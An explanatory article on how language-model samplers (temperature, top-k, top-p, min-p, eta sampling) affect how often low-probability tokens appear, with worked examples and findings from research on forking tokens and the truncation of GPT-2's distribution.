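# How Often Language Models Produce Low-Probability Outputs Under Ordinary Sampling

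## How a token is drawn and what a small probability means

A large language model is a program that continues text. It works in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step, it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, a fixed list of tens of thousands of tokens. A separate program, the sampler, picks one token from the list and appends it to the text. The model then computes new probabilities from the longer text, and the cycle repeats until the sampler picks a token that marks the end.

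At each step, a small part of the vocabulary usually holds most of the probability. The many tokens with low probabilities form the tail, and some of them do get drawn. Under plain sampling, in which the sampler draws from the model's full distribution, a token with a probability of 3% comes up about 3 times in 100 draws. Sampler settings can raise that rate, lower it or make it zero, and the same setting can have opposite effects on two tokens that both start at about 3%.

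### From scores to a draw

The model's raw output at each step is a list of scores, the logits, one for each token. A logit can be any real number, positive or negative. A function with the name softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

P(v) = exp(u(v)) / Σ exp(u(w))

Here u(v) is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1.

In a simplified example, a model completing "She took the dog for a" has a vocabulary of only three tokens: "walk" with a logit of 10.00, "run" with 7.45 and "drive" with 6.60. The exponentials of these logits are about 22,026, 1,720 and 735. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.90 for "walk", 0.07 for "run" and 0.03 for "drive". The ratio of two probabilities is the exponential of the difference between their logits, so only the differences matter. The logit for "walk" is 3.4 higher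 than the logit for "drive", which makes "walk" about 30 times as probable. A difference of 20.7 would make it about a billion times as probable.

The exponential of a finite number is always above zero, so every token with a finite logit gets some probability, however absurd it would be as a continuation. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) describes this as a necessary consequence of softmax: unrealistic continuations receive probability mass because the function has no way to give them none. An exact zero needs some other cause. The serving program vLLM, for instance, sets the logit of every token outside a user's whitelist to minus infinity. (Computer arithmetic, which has finite precision, sets a limit of its own at very small values.)

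The tokens can be pictured end to end on a line from 0 to 1, with "walk" covering the stretch from 0 to 0.90, "run" from 0.90 to 0.97, and "drive" from 0.97 to 1. The sampler generates a random number between 0 and 1 and outputs the token whose stretch contains it. In batches of 100 draws, "drive" appears three times on average, but about one batch in twenty doesn't contain it. Greedy decoding skips the random number and always outputs "walk".

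### Temperature

Temperature is a number T that divides every logit before the softmax:

P(v) = exp(u(v)/T) / Σ exp(u(w)/T)

At T = 1, the model's probabilities are unchanged. If one token is r times as probable as another at T = 1, it is r^(1/T) times as probable at temperature T. "Walk" starts out 30 times as probable as "drive". At T = 0.7 the ratio grows to about 129, and "drive" falls from 3% to about 0.8%. At T = 1.3 the ratio shrinks to about 14, and "drive" rises to 6.0%.

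Lowering the temperature never reduces a token's probability to zero. Even at T = 0.1, "drive" has a probability of about 1.7 in a million billion, which is too small to matter in practice. T = 0 would mean dividing by zero, so programs use greedy decoding instead. vLLM does this for any temperature below 0.00001.

Raising the temperature multiplies the smallest probabilities by the largest factor. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) gives the next-token probabilities for a sentence defining a rainbow, cut off just before the word "light". Between T = 1 and T = 3, the probability of "light" fell from 98.3% to 34.4%, while that of "water" rose from 0.1% to 3.4%. The combined probability of the six tokens in the paper's table fell from 99.9% to 54.2%, leaving nearly half for the rest of the vocabulary. A temperature of 3 is extreme, but any temperature above 1 shifts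 probability toward less likely tokens.

### Top-k, top-p and min-p

Truncation sets the probability of some tokens to exactly zero before the draw. Researchers introduced it because text from the full distribution tended to drift into incoherence. The rules differ in how they select the set S of tokens to keep, and then all of them rescale the survivors in the same way, so that their probabilities again add up to 1:

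P′(v) = P(v) / Σ P(w), for v in S, with the sum over the tokens w in S

A token that survives therefore becomes somewhat more probable than before, whether or not it is a good continuation.

Top-k keeps the k tokens with the highest probabilities. With k = 2 it removes "drive", and with k = 40 it keeps all three tokens.

Top-p, or nucleus sampling, comes from Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. It keeps the smallest set S for which

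Σ P(v) ≥ p, with the sum over the tokens v in S.

The sampler sorts the tokens from most to least probable and adds up their probabilities until the total reaches p. With p = 0.95, "walk" brings the total to 0.90 and "run" brings it to 0.97. The sampler stops there, and "drive" gets zero. After rescaling, "walk" has 92.8% and "run" has 7.2%.

Min-p sets a cut-off relative to the most probable token. It keeps v if

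P(v) ≥ m × P(most probable token),

where m is a base value that the user chooses. Nguyen and colleagues, who proposed the rule, recommend a value between 0.05 and 0.1. With m = 0.05 the cut-off in the example is 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045. "Run" clears it and "drive" does not, so min-p leaves the same two tokens as top-p did.

In a different text, thirty tokens might be equally probable, at about 3.3% each, such as thirty possible names for a character who has just walked into a story. Top-p 0.95 keeps 29 of them, because 28 add up to only 93.3%. The remaining 29 rise to about 3.4% each, and which name is dropped depends only on how the program sorts equal values. Min-p with a base value of 0.05 keeps all thirty, since its cut-off is now below 0.2%. So the same settings that make "drive" impossible at 3% keep nearly all the names at 3.3%. Whether a token with a probability of a few percent is kept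 depends on how the rest of the probability is spread. Holtzman and colleagues found that the set top-p keeps tends to range from one token to about a thousand.

*Epsilon sampling* does not depend on the rest of the distribution. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) defines it as keeping every token whose probability exceeds a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.02, it keeps "drive" and all thirty names.

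Real distributions often fall between these two invented ones, and small changes in the sampling settings then affect which tokens are kept. Nguyen and colleagues also printed the probabilities after the words "The battle that ensued": 70.3% for "was", 9.5% for "lasted", 6.2% for "between", 4.5% for "left" and 3.2% for "would". If these are the five most probable tokens, top-p 0.95 keeps "would", because the five total only 93.7%. Top-p 0.90 removes "would", because the first four already total 90.5%. Min-p 0.05 also removes "would", because its cut-off here is 3.5%.

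### The order of temperature and truncation

Users can combine these settings, but Mistral AI's *Concept Deep Dive*, a documentation page on samplers, warns that their order affects the final distribution. Top-p and min-p work on probabilities, so if the sampler applies temperature first, they work on the reshaped probabilities.

If temperature is applied first at T = 0.7, followed by top-p 0.95, the probability of "walk" rises to 96.7%. This exceeds 95%, so top-p removes every other token and the step becomes deterministic, even though nobody asked for greedy decoding. If top-p is applied first, it keeps both "walk" and "run", at their original 90% and 7%, and the temperature then changes these to 97.5% and 2.5%. At T = 1.3, the order determines whether "drive" can be drawn. Applying temperature first lowers the combined probability of "walk" and "run" to 94.0%, just below the threshold,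 so "drive" stays in at 6.0%. Applying top-p first removes "drive".

| Setting | "walk" | "run" | "drive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 90% | 7% | 3% |
| T = 0.7 | 96.7% | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| T = 1.3 | 82.4% | 11.6% | 6.0% |
| Top-p 0.95, or min-p 0.05 | 92.8% | 7.2% | 0 |
| T = 0.7, then top-p 0.95 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p 0.95, then T = 0.7 | 97.5% | 2.5% | 0 |
| T = 1.3, then top-p 0.95 | 82.4% | 11.6% | 6.0% |
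| Top-p 0.95, then T = 1.3 | 87.7% | 12.3% | 0 |

When temperature is applied before min-p, min-p keeps a token if its logit is at most T × ln(1/m) below the highest logit, where T is the temperature and m is the base value. For m = 0.05, ln(1/m) is about 3.0. "Drive" is 3.4 below "walk", so min-p keeps it only when T is above about 1.14. "Run" is 2.55 below "walk", so min-p removes it when T is below about 0.85. When temperature is applied after min-p, the cutoff stays about 3.0 below the highest logit at every temperature.

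vLLM applies the temperature first, then min-p, then top-k and top-p. llama.cpp, which many people use to run models on their own computers, applies the temperature last. Debian's *llama-server* manual page gives the default order as top-k, top-p, min-p, temperature, with default values of 40, 0.95, 0.05 and 0.80. (The other filters in the default chain are switched off.) In the example, those defaults leave "walk" at 96.1% and "run" at 3.9%. In vLLM's order, the same settings remove "run", because the temperature first brings "walk" to 94.8% and "run" to 3.9%, which is below the resulting min-p cut-off of 4.7%. Copying settings from one program to the other can therefore make a random step deterministic without the user noticing.

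Nguyen and colleagues applied the temperature before the cut-off. They wanted a high temperature to admit more candidates when the distribution is flat, and expected the relative cut-off to exclude the worst of them. Their results partly support this. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, Mistral 7B at T = 1.5 answered 18.42% correctly with min-p and 0.68% with top-p, but at T = 3 it answered none correctly with either method.

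Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Min-k Sampling*, object that this order ties together two effects which a user may want to control separately: more variety among plausible tokens, and the admission of tokens from the tail. Their alternative works on the logits. It sorts them from highest to lowest and computes, for each rank i,

(logit at rank i − logit at rank i + 1) / (i × R),

where R is the distance from the highest logit to the lowest. It cuts the list after the rank with the largest value, with a fallback for very flat distributions. Dividing all logits by T shrinks the gap and R by the same factor, so T cancels and the set of candidates is the same at every temperature. Applied to the dog sentence the method keeps only "walk", because the drop from "walk" to "run" is 2.55 and the drop from "run" to "drive" is 0.85, which the rank then halves. Top-k has the same indifference to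 temperature for a simpler reason, namely that dividing by a positive number leaves the ranking as it was. The probabilities within the kept set still change with T.

### From one token to a whole text

A continuation, or path, is a sequence of tokens that follows a given text. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with all the earlier tokens in place:

P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

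Suppose the sampler draws "drive", which has a probability of 3%, and each of the next fifty tokens of a particular text then has a probability of 99%. The exact string has a probability of 0.03 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 1.8%. Nearly all of the improbability comes from the first token, because once the sampler has drawn it, the rest follows about three times in five.

A string of fifty tokens, each the most probable at its step with a probability of 90%, has a total probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The exact text that greedy decoding would produce is therefore rarer under plain sampling than the text that begins with "drive". Top-p 0.95 keeps the most probable token at every step, so the string of 90% tokens stays possible, and rescaling raises its probability. The probability of the string that begins with "drive" drops to zero because truncation removes a token it needs. Whether a sampler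 can produce a string thus depends on the individual steps and can't be determined from the string's total probability alone.

Usually the question of interest concerns a kind of answer rather than an exact string, for example any continuation in which the dog travels by car. The probability of a kind of answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the strings that belong to it:

P(A) = Σ P(y), with the sum over the strings y in A

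If ten thousand different wordings of the same kind of answer each have a probability of 0.003%, together they add up to 30%, so that kind of answer appears in almost a third of samples even though each wording is rare. Having many wordings also weakens the effect of truncation. In a full vocabulary, the dog could go for a "ride" in the car, or for a "walk" that ends at the car park, so removing "drive" still leaves other ways to produce the answer.

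### Repeated draws

If an outcome has probability p in one draw, it fails to appear with probability 1 − p. In n independent draws it fails every time with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

An outcome with a probability of p = 3% per draw has about a 50% chance of appearing at least once in 23 independent draws, and about a 95% chance in 100. When p is small, the chance reaches 50% after about 0.7/p draws and 95% after about 3/p. For a one-in-a-billion outcome, that is about 700 million draws and three billion draws. One person typing prompts could not make that many draws, but a service with enough users might.

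By the same formula, an outcome that never appears in 100 samples could still have a probability as high as about 3%, because an outcome with that probability is absent from about one in twenty batches of 100. Ruling out probabilities above one in a thousand with the same 95% confidence takes about 3,000 samples in which the outcome never appears.

Small probabilities also add up over the length of a single text. Suppose the tail mass, the sum of the probabilities of all tokens in the tail, is 3% at every step. Even if each tail token has a probability far below one in a thousand, about 95% of 100-token texts will contain at least one.

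The formula applies only if p stays the same from draw to draw and the draws are independent. Rewording the question changes the context and therefore p. A fixed seed, the starting value of the random number generator, can make a program repeat the same "random" choice on every run, so that a thousand runs give no more information than one. Debian's manual page gives a random seed as the default. If truncation has set p to zero, the formula gives zero for every n, and more attempts with the same settings will not help.

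### What a figure of 3% can refer to

A statement that "drive" has a probability of 3% may describe the model's output, the English language, or the behaviour of a program. These three probabilities can differ, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

The token's probability of 0.03 is an exact fact about the model, and it is easy to check without sampling by computing the softmax of the logits for that context. It holds only for that context, since a different sentence about the same dog will have different logits.

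As a statement about language, a 3% probability for "drive" after "She took the dog for a" means that writers who have got that far continue with "drive" about 3% of the time. The model can be wrong about this, and *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) derives a limit on how wrong a small probability could be. Suppose the true probability of any token is at most e^δ times the model's probability, where δ is a limit on the model's error. Take a token that never occurs in real language at this point, and let P be the probability the model gives it. The true probabilities of all the other tokens add up to 1, while the model's probabilities for them add up to 1 − P. So 1 is at most e^δ × (1 − P), and P is at most 1 − e^(−δ).

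A cut-off at 3% is certain to remove every impossible token only if no token's true probability is more than about 1.03 times the model's figure. That is a demanding condition, because it must hold across tens of thousands of tokens. If true probabilities could be as much as 1.5 times the model's figures, the model could give an impossible token a probability as high as 33%. This is a worst case, not an estimate of how often models err that badly. A cut-off that removes every impossible token can also remove many good ones. In the example of the thirty names, a cut-off at 4% would remove every name.

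The model's probabilities are also hard to read as judgements because they don't show why several tokens share the probability. Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) point out in *Control the Temperature* that many continuations may be equally acceptable, or only one may be correct and the model has failed to single it out. The thirty names are an example of the first case, and thirty candidate answers to a sum would be an example of the second. Both distributions could have the same probabilities, and a truncation rule would then treat them identically.

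For the program, a probability of 3% means that about three out of 100 runs print "drive". This holds at T = 1 with no truncation, no other adjustment to the logits, and a random number generator that works properly. By default, vLLM reports log-probabilities computed from the original logits, before it applies any temperature or repetition penalty, so they can differ from the probabilities used for sampling. With the dog sentence at T = 0.7 and top-p 0.95, the program will print "walk" every time, but vLLM can still report a log-probability of −3.51 for "drive", which corresponds to 3%.

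## Unlikely tokens that change the final answer

Most unlikely tokens change only the wording of an answer. A model that writes "thus" where it would usually write "so" can still get a sum right. At some positions, however, a different token leads to a different result. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, called these *forking tokens* and looked for them in GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model.

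### The forking-paths experiment

The method starts from a single answer, which the model writes by greedy decoding, reasoning included. At each position of this answer, the researchers took up to ten of the most probable tokens and kept those with a probability of at least 5%. They put each of these tokens in turn at that position, left everything before it unchanged, and let the model write 30 continuations from there. A second model, Google's Gemini Flash, extracted the final answer from each continuation. For every position, this gives a distribution over final answers:

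D(a) = Σ P(w) × D(a | w), with the sum over the tested tokens w

Here P(w) is the model's probability for token w at that position, and D(a | w) is the weight of answer a among the continuations that begin with w. Where the choice of token has little effect on the answer, D barely changes from one position to the next. A statistical test identified the positions where D jumps, called *change points*.

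The researchers also calculated a *survival rate*. This is the chance that a sampler gets from the start of the greedy answer to its end without drawing an alternative that would shift the distribution of final answers by a large amount. If h(t) is the combined probability of such alternatives at position t, survival is the product of 1 − h(t) over all positions. (The formula printed in the paper subtracts the product of the h(t) from 1. That value would rise along the text, while the paper's curves fall.)

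The experiment covered seven tasks with about 30 questions each. Each answer required sampling about a million tokens and cost about two dollars.

| Task | Answers with a change point | Mean survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| Following a coin through several flips | 0% | 20% |
| Joining the last letters of four names | 63% | 30% |
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 30% | 33% |
| Grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K) | 27% | 18% |
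| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 43% | 13% |
| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 32% | 26% |
| Short stories with a choice of two endings | 7% | 27% |

These figures are rough, since a share of 27% in a sample of 30 is compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 46%. Some change points are also trivial. In the last-letter task, the distribution often did not settle until the model wrote the answer.

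For rare draws, the survival rate is more informative than the change-point test. A token with a probability of 5% hardly moves D even if it always leads to a different answer, so the test tends to miss it. This may be why the coin task has no change points but a survival rate of only 20%. If forty positions each had one such token, survival would fall to 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%, which is the lowest average in the table.

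In one HotpotQA example, the model had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common final answer until the 34th position, where greedy decoding chose "Mia". After that, nearly every continuation ended with Mia Sara, who was born in 1967. In a physics question, the model wrote an equation that gave the correct answer, 8.9 m/s². When it wrote out the result, it gave "9" a probability of 54% and "8" a probability of 29%. Greedy decoding chose "9" and wrote 9.8, and the distribution of final answers then concentrated on that wrong value.

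In both cases the most probable token was the wrong one, and a less probable one could have led to the right answer. More generally, Bigelow and colleagues found almost no correlation between a token's probability and the chance that it was a change point, and the slight correlation they found was positive. They tested only tokens with a probability of at least 5%, so their results don't show how often a 3% token like "drive" would change an answer.

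### Why one draw can settle the answer

After a draw, the model continues from a text that contains the token but not the probability it had.

Bigelow and colleagues illustrate how one token can change the final answer with a question about the current British head of state. If the reasoning begins "The current year is 2021", the answer that fits is Queen Elizabeth, but if the year is 2024, it is King Charles. Suppose "2021" has a probability of 5%, and 95% of the continuations after it name the Queen. This branch adds only 4.75 percentage points to the overall probability of a wrong answer, but once the model samples "2021", that probability becomes 95%.

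The probability of the last few tokens is therefore a poor guide to how likely the model was to reach that answer from the start. In the actress example, a confidence estimate at the end of the answer gave Mia Sara nearly 100%, although answers sampled from the beginning most often named Robin Tunney.

Forks can occur at tokens that carry little meaning. In an arithmetic problem about electricity, the most common final answer was $3,528 if the next token was an opening parenthesis and $504 if it was "by". Both were wrong, and the correct answer, 21, which had been the most common at the start, had disappeared by then.

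### Forks in newer models

Measured shares are noisy with only 30 continuations per token. When the true share is 50%, the measured share has a standard error of 9 percentage points with 30 continuations and 3.5 points with 200. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) therefore repeated the analysis with 200 continuations on 100 MMLU questions. It used Llama 3 8B and a version of Llama 8B trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to write out long reasoning before it answers.

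Most of the small fluctuations were sampling noise, so the constant fluctuation described in 2024 was partly an effect of small samples. Sharp jumps at a few positions remained in both models. The comparison of forks that moved more than 15% of the probability to other answers used 35 questions, and 21 questions had forks above 20%. The reasoning model was resampled only once per sentence, so its results can't show which token was responsible.

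In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined solutions token by token, using seven open models and 230 mathematics problems. They sampled one solution from each model for each problem, using the sampler settings recommended by the model's provider, and then ran 64 continuations from each position. A *cliff token* is one after which the share of correct continuations drops by more than 10 percentage points plus a margin for sampling noise, in practice at least 18 points. They found 709 cliff tokens in 358 of the 1,610 solutions. Raising the base threshold from 10 to 20 points reduced the count to 202.

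In one solution, Llama 3.1 8B had to factor 1,092 into primes, 2 × 2 × 3 × 7 × 13, but it sampled a "7" where the 3 belonged. Most continuations from that point failed, and this one gave 22 as the sum of the distinct primes instead of 25.

Ko and colleagues tested whether such tokens cause failures by taking wrong solutions and sampling new continuations from just before and just after the first cliff token. For Llama 3.1 8B on grade-school problems, 60% of the continuations that started before the token were correct, compared with 23% of those that started after it.

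The same data show how often the models were uncertain at all. The usual measure is entropy, −Σ P(v) ln P(v), which is zero when one token has all the probability. The sentence about the dog has an entropy of 0.39. Ko and colleagues set the limit for "nearly certain" at 0.056, the entropy when one token has a probability of 99% and another has 1%.

| Model | Positions above the entropy limit | Draws other than the top token, share of all tokens | The same draws, share of cliff tokens |
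|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 30.9% | 3.1% | 17.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.1% | 2.5% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 35.7% | 3.5% | 28.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.1% | 4.8% | 52.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.4% | 4.0% | 54.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 25.6% | 3.6% | 62.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 22.4% | 2.7% | 21.4% |

Draws other than the most probable token are thus 6 to 17 times as common among cliff tokens as among tokens in general. Still, nearly all such draws are harmless. A 200-token solution would contain five to ten of them, while the study found fewer than one cliff token per two solutions.

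These draws are not necessarily improbable, since the second choice at a position may have a probability of 40%. Only six of the 709 cliffs came from drawing a token with a probability of 1% or less where the model was nearly certain of another token. In the Qwen3 and Llama families, a smaller share of the larger models' cliffs came from these draws, and a larger share came from tokens with a probability above 99%, which greedy decoding would also have chosen.

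### Critical positions and selective sampling

High entropy alone does not identify a fork. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) found high entropy at only a minority of positions in written-out reasoning and called the tokens there forking tokens. But *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) argues that these are often positions where the candidates mean the same thing, such as "company" and "company's". According to *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025), fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens have a role in planning the solution. The rest can still affect the answer, because a wrong digit can make a sum wrong without changing the plan. When *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) used model confidence to choose branching points in competition problems, the most frequent tokens there were variables, digits and operators.

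Troshin and colleagues directly measured how a draw affects the final answer. In one of their examples, Llama 3.1 8B was adding up the cost of sports gear and had correctly worked out that a pair of cleats cost 20 yen, two thirds of 30. After "So the cleats cost", it gave "20" a probability of 0.68 and "30" a probability of 0.32. Drawing "30" led it to write "30 − 20 = 10" and reach a total of 105 instead of 115. Truncation doesn't help here, since even min-p with a base value of 0.1 removes only tokens with a probability below 0.068, and "30" is far above that.

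Their *sampling risk* compares the greedy choice with an average draw:

risk(x) = R(x) − Σ P(v) × R(x, v)

R is 1 if greedy decoding from that point on reaches the correct answer and 0 otherwise. For the cleats, the risk is 1 − 0.68 = 0.32. The researchers examined the positions of whole numbers in 100 correct greedy answers and found that some had a high risk, typically where entropy was also high. They attribute models' drop in mathematical accuracy at high temperatures to wrong tokens at such positions.

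The way the evidence was selected favors that conclusion, because a different token can only do harm in an answer that greedy decoding already gets right. The physics question above is the opposite case, since the top token was the mistake.

The proposed sampler, *selective sampling*, switches between greedy decoding and random draws. To train it, the researchers took correct greedy answers, tried each of the eight most probable tokens at every position, and completed each version greedily to check whether the final answer stayed correct. A small classifier was trained on the results to predict risky positions from the model's internal activations. The sampler takes the most probable token wherever the classifier predicts a risk, and elsewhere it draws at the chosen temperature with min-p 0.1.

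The researchers plotted each method's accuracy against variety across temperatures and scored the method by the area under the curve. Selective sampling scored 0.42 on GSM8K (compared with 0.38 for min-p alone), 0.47 on a variant with altered names and numbers (compared with 0.40), and 0.30 on a set of pre-algebra problems (compared with 0.25). A method that lowers the temperature according to entropy did worse than min-p on all three, which again suggests that entropy leaves out relevant information. At temperatures up to 0.5, selective sampling and min-p performed similarly.

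The share of critical positions depends on the task. At a temperature of 1, selective sampling used greedy decoding at about 2% of positions on GSM8K, 10% on the variant and 37% on pre-algebra. (The paper labels these values as percentages but prints them as 0.02, 0.10 and 0.37, which look like fractions.) The classifier is 85% accurate on pre-algebra, so part of the 37% may be false alarms. It works only for the model whose activations it was trained on.

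### Recovery after an unlikely token

Bigelow and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with a person who says "hole" instead of "hotel". The person would correct the slip, whereas a language model might change the story to fit the wrong word. Newer models sometimes correct themselves. Ko and colleagues found that 32.4% of the 358 solutions with a cliff token still ended with the correct answer. In one solution by Qwen3-4B, the chance of success fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one cliff and from 0.44 to 0.16 at another. It rose to 0.80 after the model wrote "But wait" and began to check its arithmetic.

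Reasoning models seem to recover more often. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted nine open models in the middle of correct reasoning. They inserted text such as a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, random characters or an unrelated Wikipedia paragraph, then sampled eight continuations each time. In most settings, nearly all problems still had at least five correct continuations out of eight. Larger models recovered better, and early disruptions did more damage than late ones. Models often began the correction with phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and the correction could more than triple the length of the reasoning.

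This is weaker evidence about sampling than it appears. The researchers used only problems that all nine models had solved, and they counted a problem as robust even if three of its eight continuations failed. Random characters are also much easier to notice than a plausible wrong digit, the kind of token a sampler is likely to draw.

Other experiments found less recovery. *Process or Result?* (2025) reports that reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, had difficulty spotting wrong results that researchers had planted in their reasoning. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), models explicitly corrected a planted error in 27% of continuations, and some of the other continuations reached the right answer without using the error. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) tested four open models with roughly 7 to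 14 billion parameters, none trained specifically for long reasoning. The models solved fewer than 40% of the problems even when researchers showed them where the error was, although inserting an expression of doubt steered them away from wrong paths.

Newer models therefore still have forks like those reported in 2024, where a single token can change the final answer, but a model that has learned to check its work is more likely to recover from a wrong token. How much more likely is unknown for the largest models, because the token-by-token experiments since GPT-3.5 have used models with at most 8 billion parameters.

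## GPT-2 and the argument for cutting off the tail

The errors in the mathematical solutions that Ko and colleagues examined rarely came from very unlikely tokens. Yet much of truncation's popularity comes from an argument that Holtzman and colleagues made in 2019 about GPT-2, which OpenAI had presented that February. They argued that plain sampling produced gibberish because the tens of thousands of unlikely tokens in the tail have too much probability in total.

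### The 2019 comparison

The experiment used GPT-2 Large, which has 762 million parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. Given the opening of a web document, at most 40 tokens long, the model wrote a continuation until it produced an end marker or reached 200 tokens. Each decoding method was used to generate 5,000 continuations. The methods included greedy decoding, plain sampling, top-k, top-p and beam search. Beam search keeps several partial texts at once (here 16), extends all of them and retains those with the highest total probability.

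The main measure was perplexity:

exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)), with the sum over the n tokens of the text

A perplexity of 12 means the model gave the tokens a geometric mean probability of one in 12. Human text scored 12.38, and Holtzman and colleagues argued that a good method should come close to this value. Very low perplexity is a fault too, since it means the text is too predictable.

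Self-BLEU measures how much each text overlaps with the others, so a lower value means more variety. A text counted as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. For the last measure, HUSE, 20 people rated how typical each of 200 texts seemed. A classifier was then used to distinguish machine text from human text using only these ratings and the model's probabilities, and a higher score means the classifier did worse.

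| Method | Perplexity | Self-BLEU | Repetitive texts | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 12.38 | 0.31 | 0.28% | – |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 0.50 | 73.66% | – |
| Beam search, 16 beams | 1.48 | 0.44 | 28.94% | – |
| Plain sampling | 22.73 | 0.28 | 0.22% | 0.67 |
| T = 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.35 | 0.66% | 0.79 |
| Top-k 40 | 6.88 | 0.39 | 0.78% | 0.19 |
| Top-k 40, T = 0.7 | 3.48 | 0.44 | 8.86% | 0.08 |
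| Top-k 640 | 13.82 | 0.32 | 0.28% | 0.94 |
| Top-p 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.32 | 0.36% | 0.97 |

Greedy decoding and beam search got stuck in loops because each repetition of a phrase made the next one more probable. Plain sampling almost never looped, but its perplexity was nearly twice that of human text, and one sample contained an invented word, "umidauda", apparently the name of a bird species. Top-p came closest to human text in perplexity and had the best HUSE score. Top-k 640 did nearly as well, but top-k 40 had a worse HUSE score than plain sampling, so removing too much of the distribution was also a problem.

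Top-k and top-p at first scored close to 0 on HUSE, because a truncated sampler gives many human texts a probability of zero, which makes them easy for the classifier to identify. Holtzman and colleagues therefore mixed the full distribution back in, with a weight of 0.1, when they generated the texts for this test. Top-p 0.95 removes at most 5% of the probability at each step, so the mixture left up to 0.5% on the tokens it would have removed. At a rate of 0.5%, 63% of 200-token texts contain at least one of these tokens. The texts with the best score in the study therefore probably included some tail tokens, and an occasional one can't have done much damage.

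### A small tail over a long text

If GPT-2's distribution matched human writing exactly, its plain samples would have about the same perplexity as human text. Their perplexity is 22.73, compared with 12.38 for human text, so something in the distribution is wrong. Holtzman and colleagues argued that the error is in the tail, where each token has little probability but the tokens together have more than they should. Each tail token that the sampler draws then becomes part of the context for everything after it.

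Suppose that the tail holds 1% of the probability at every step and that 40,000 tokens share it equally. Each then has a probability of one in four million, and any particular one will hardly ever appear. But the probability of drawing at least one of them in 200 tokens is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87,

and the average text of that length contains two. With a tail mass of 0.1% the figure is 18% for 200 tokens and 86% for 2,000. To keep it below 5% in a 200-token text, the tail mass would have to be under about 0.026%.

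This calculation counts draws from the tail, but such a draw isn't necessarily a mistake, because people use rare words too. If 1% of the tokens in human text also came from the tail, then 87% of human texts of this length would contain at least one such token. The argument holds only if GPT-2 draws these tokens more often than people use them, or draws them in the wrong places.

The evidence that plain sampling produces too many rare words is weak. Holtzman and colleagues compared how often words of each frequency rank occur in sampled and human text, and found that plain sampling used rare words only slightly too often. The coefficient that summarises the rank-frequency curve was 0.93 for both. Misplaced rare words therefore probably contributed more to the perplexity gap than a surplus of them, although the study did not separate the two effects.

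### The model as a smoothed distribution

*Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) argues that models put probability on tokens that don't fit because of the way training penalises errors. For each token in the training text, the penalty is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave it. The penalty is 0.1 for a probability of 90% and 13.8 for one in a million, and it grows without limit as P approaches zero. Because a model can't identify exactly which tokens are impossible, leaving a little probability on all of them is the safest way to avoid very large penalties.

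Hewitt and colleagues described the result as a mixture:

P(v) = λ × P*(v) + (1 − λ) × Q(v)

P* is the true distribution, Q is a smoothing distribution that is nearly uniform over the vocabulary, and λ is close to 1. Sampling from P therefore means drawing from the true distribution most of the time and from near-random noise otherwise. With λ = 0.99, a 200-token text contains two draws from the noise on average. On this account, truncation is an attempt to undo the smoothing.

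They demonstrated the effect with a 5-gram model, an older kind of language model that predicts each word from how often it followed the previous four in the training text. Without smoothing, the model produced locally coherent text. After they mixed in a uniform distribution, a sentence about a skin disorder turned into unrelated words, including "Volvo" and "prostate", as soon as the sampler drew a word that had never followed the previous four. The new four-word history was also absent from the training text, so the model could only sample from the uniform distribution.

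A neural model doesn't fail this abruptly. Hewitt and colleagues note that it can treat "home" much as it treats "house", even in a context where it has only seen "house". The 5-gram example shows that a single bad token can ruin a text, but not how often this happens in a neural model.

The mixture also implies a cutoff. If the noise makes up 20% of the mixture and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, each token gets about 0.2/50,000, or four in a million, from the noise. Any token with a much higher probability must have some probability in the true distribution. By this standard, top-p removes far too much. GPT-2 Large gives "Trump" a probability of 96% after "Donald", so top-p 0.95 removes every other token. After "My name", it removes every token except "is", including "was".

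Hewitt and colleagues proposed *eta sampling*, which keeps a token if its probability exceeds

η = min(ε, √ε × e^(−h)),

where h is the entropy of the distribution and ε is a setting of about 0.0009. The second term takes over when h is above about 3.5, the entropy of a choice among 33 equally likely tokens. For "She took the dog for a" the threshold is 0.0009, which "drive" clears easily. If ten thousand tokens were equally likely, each with a probability of 0.0001, a fixed threshold of 0.0009 would remove them all, but η falls to about three in a million and keeps them.

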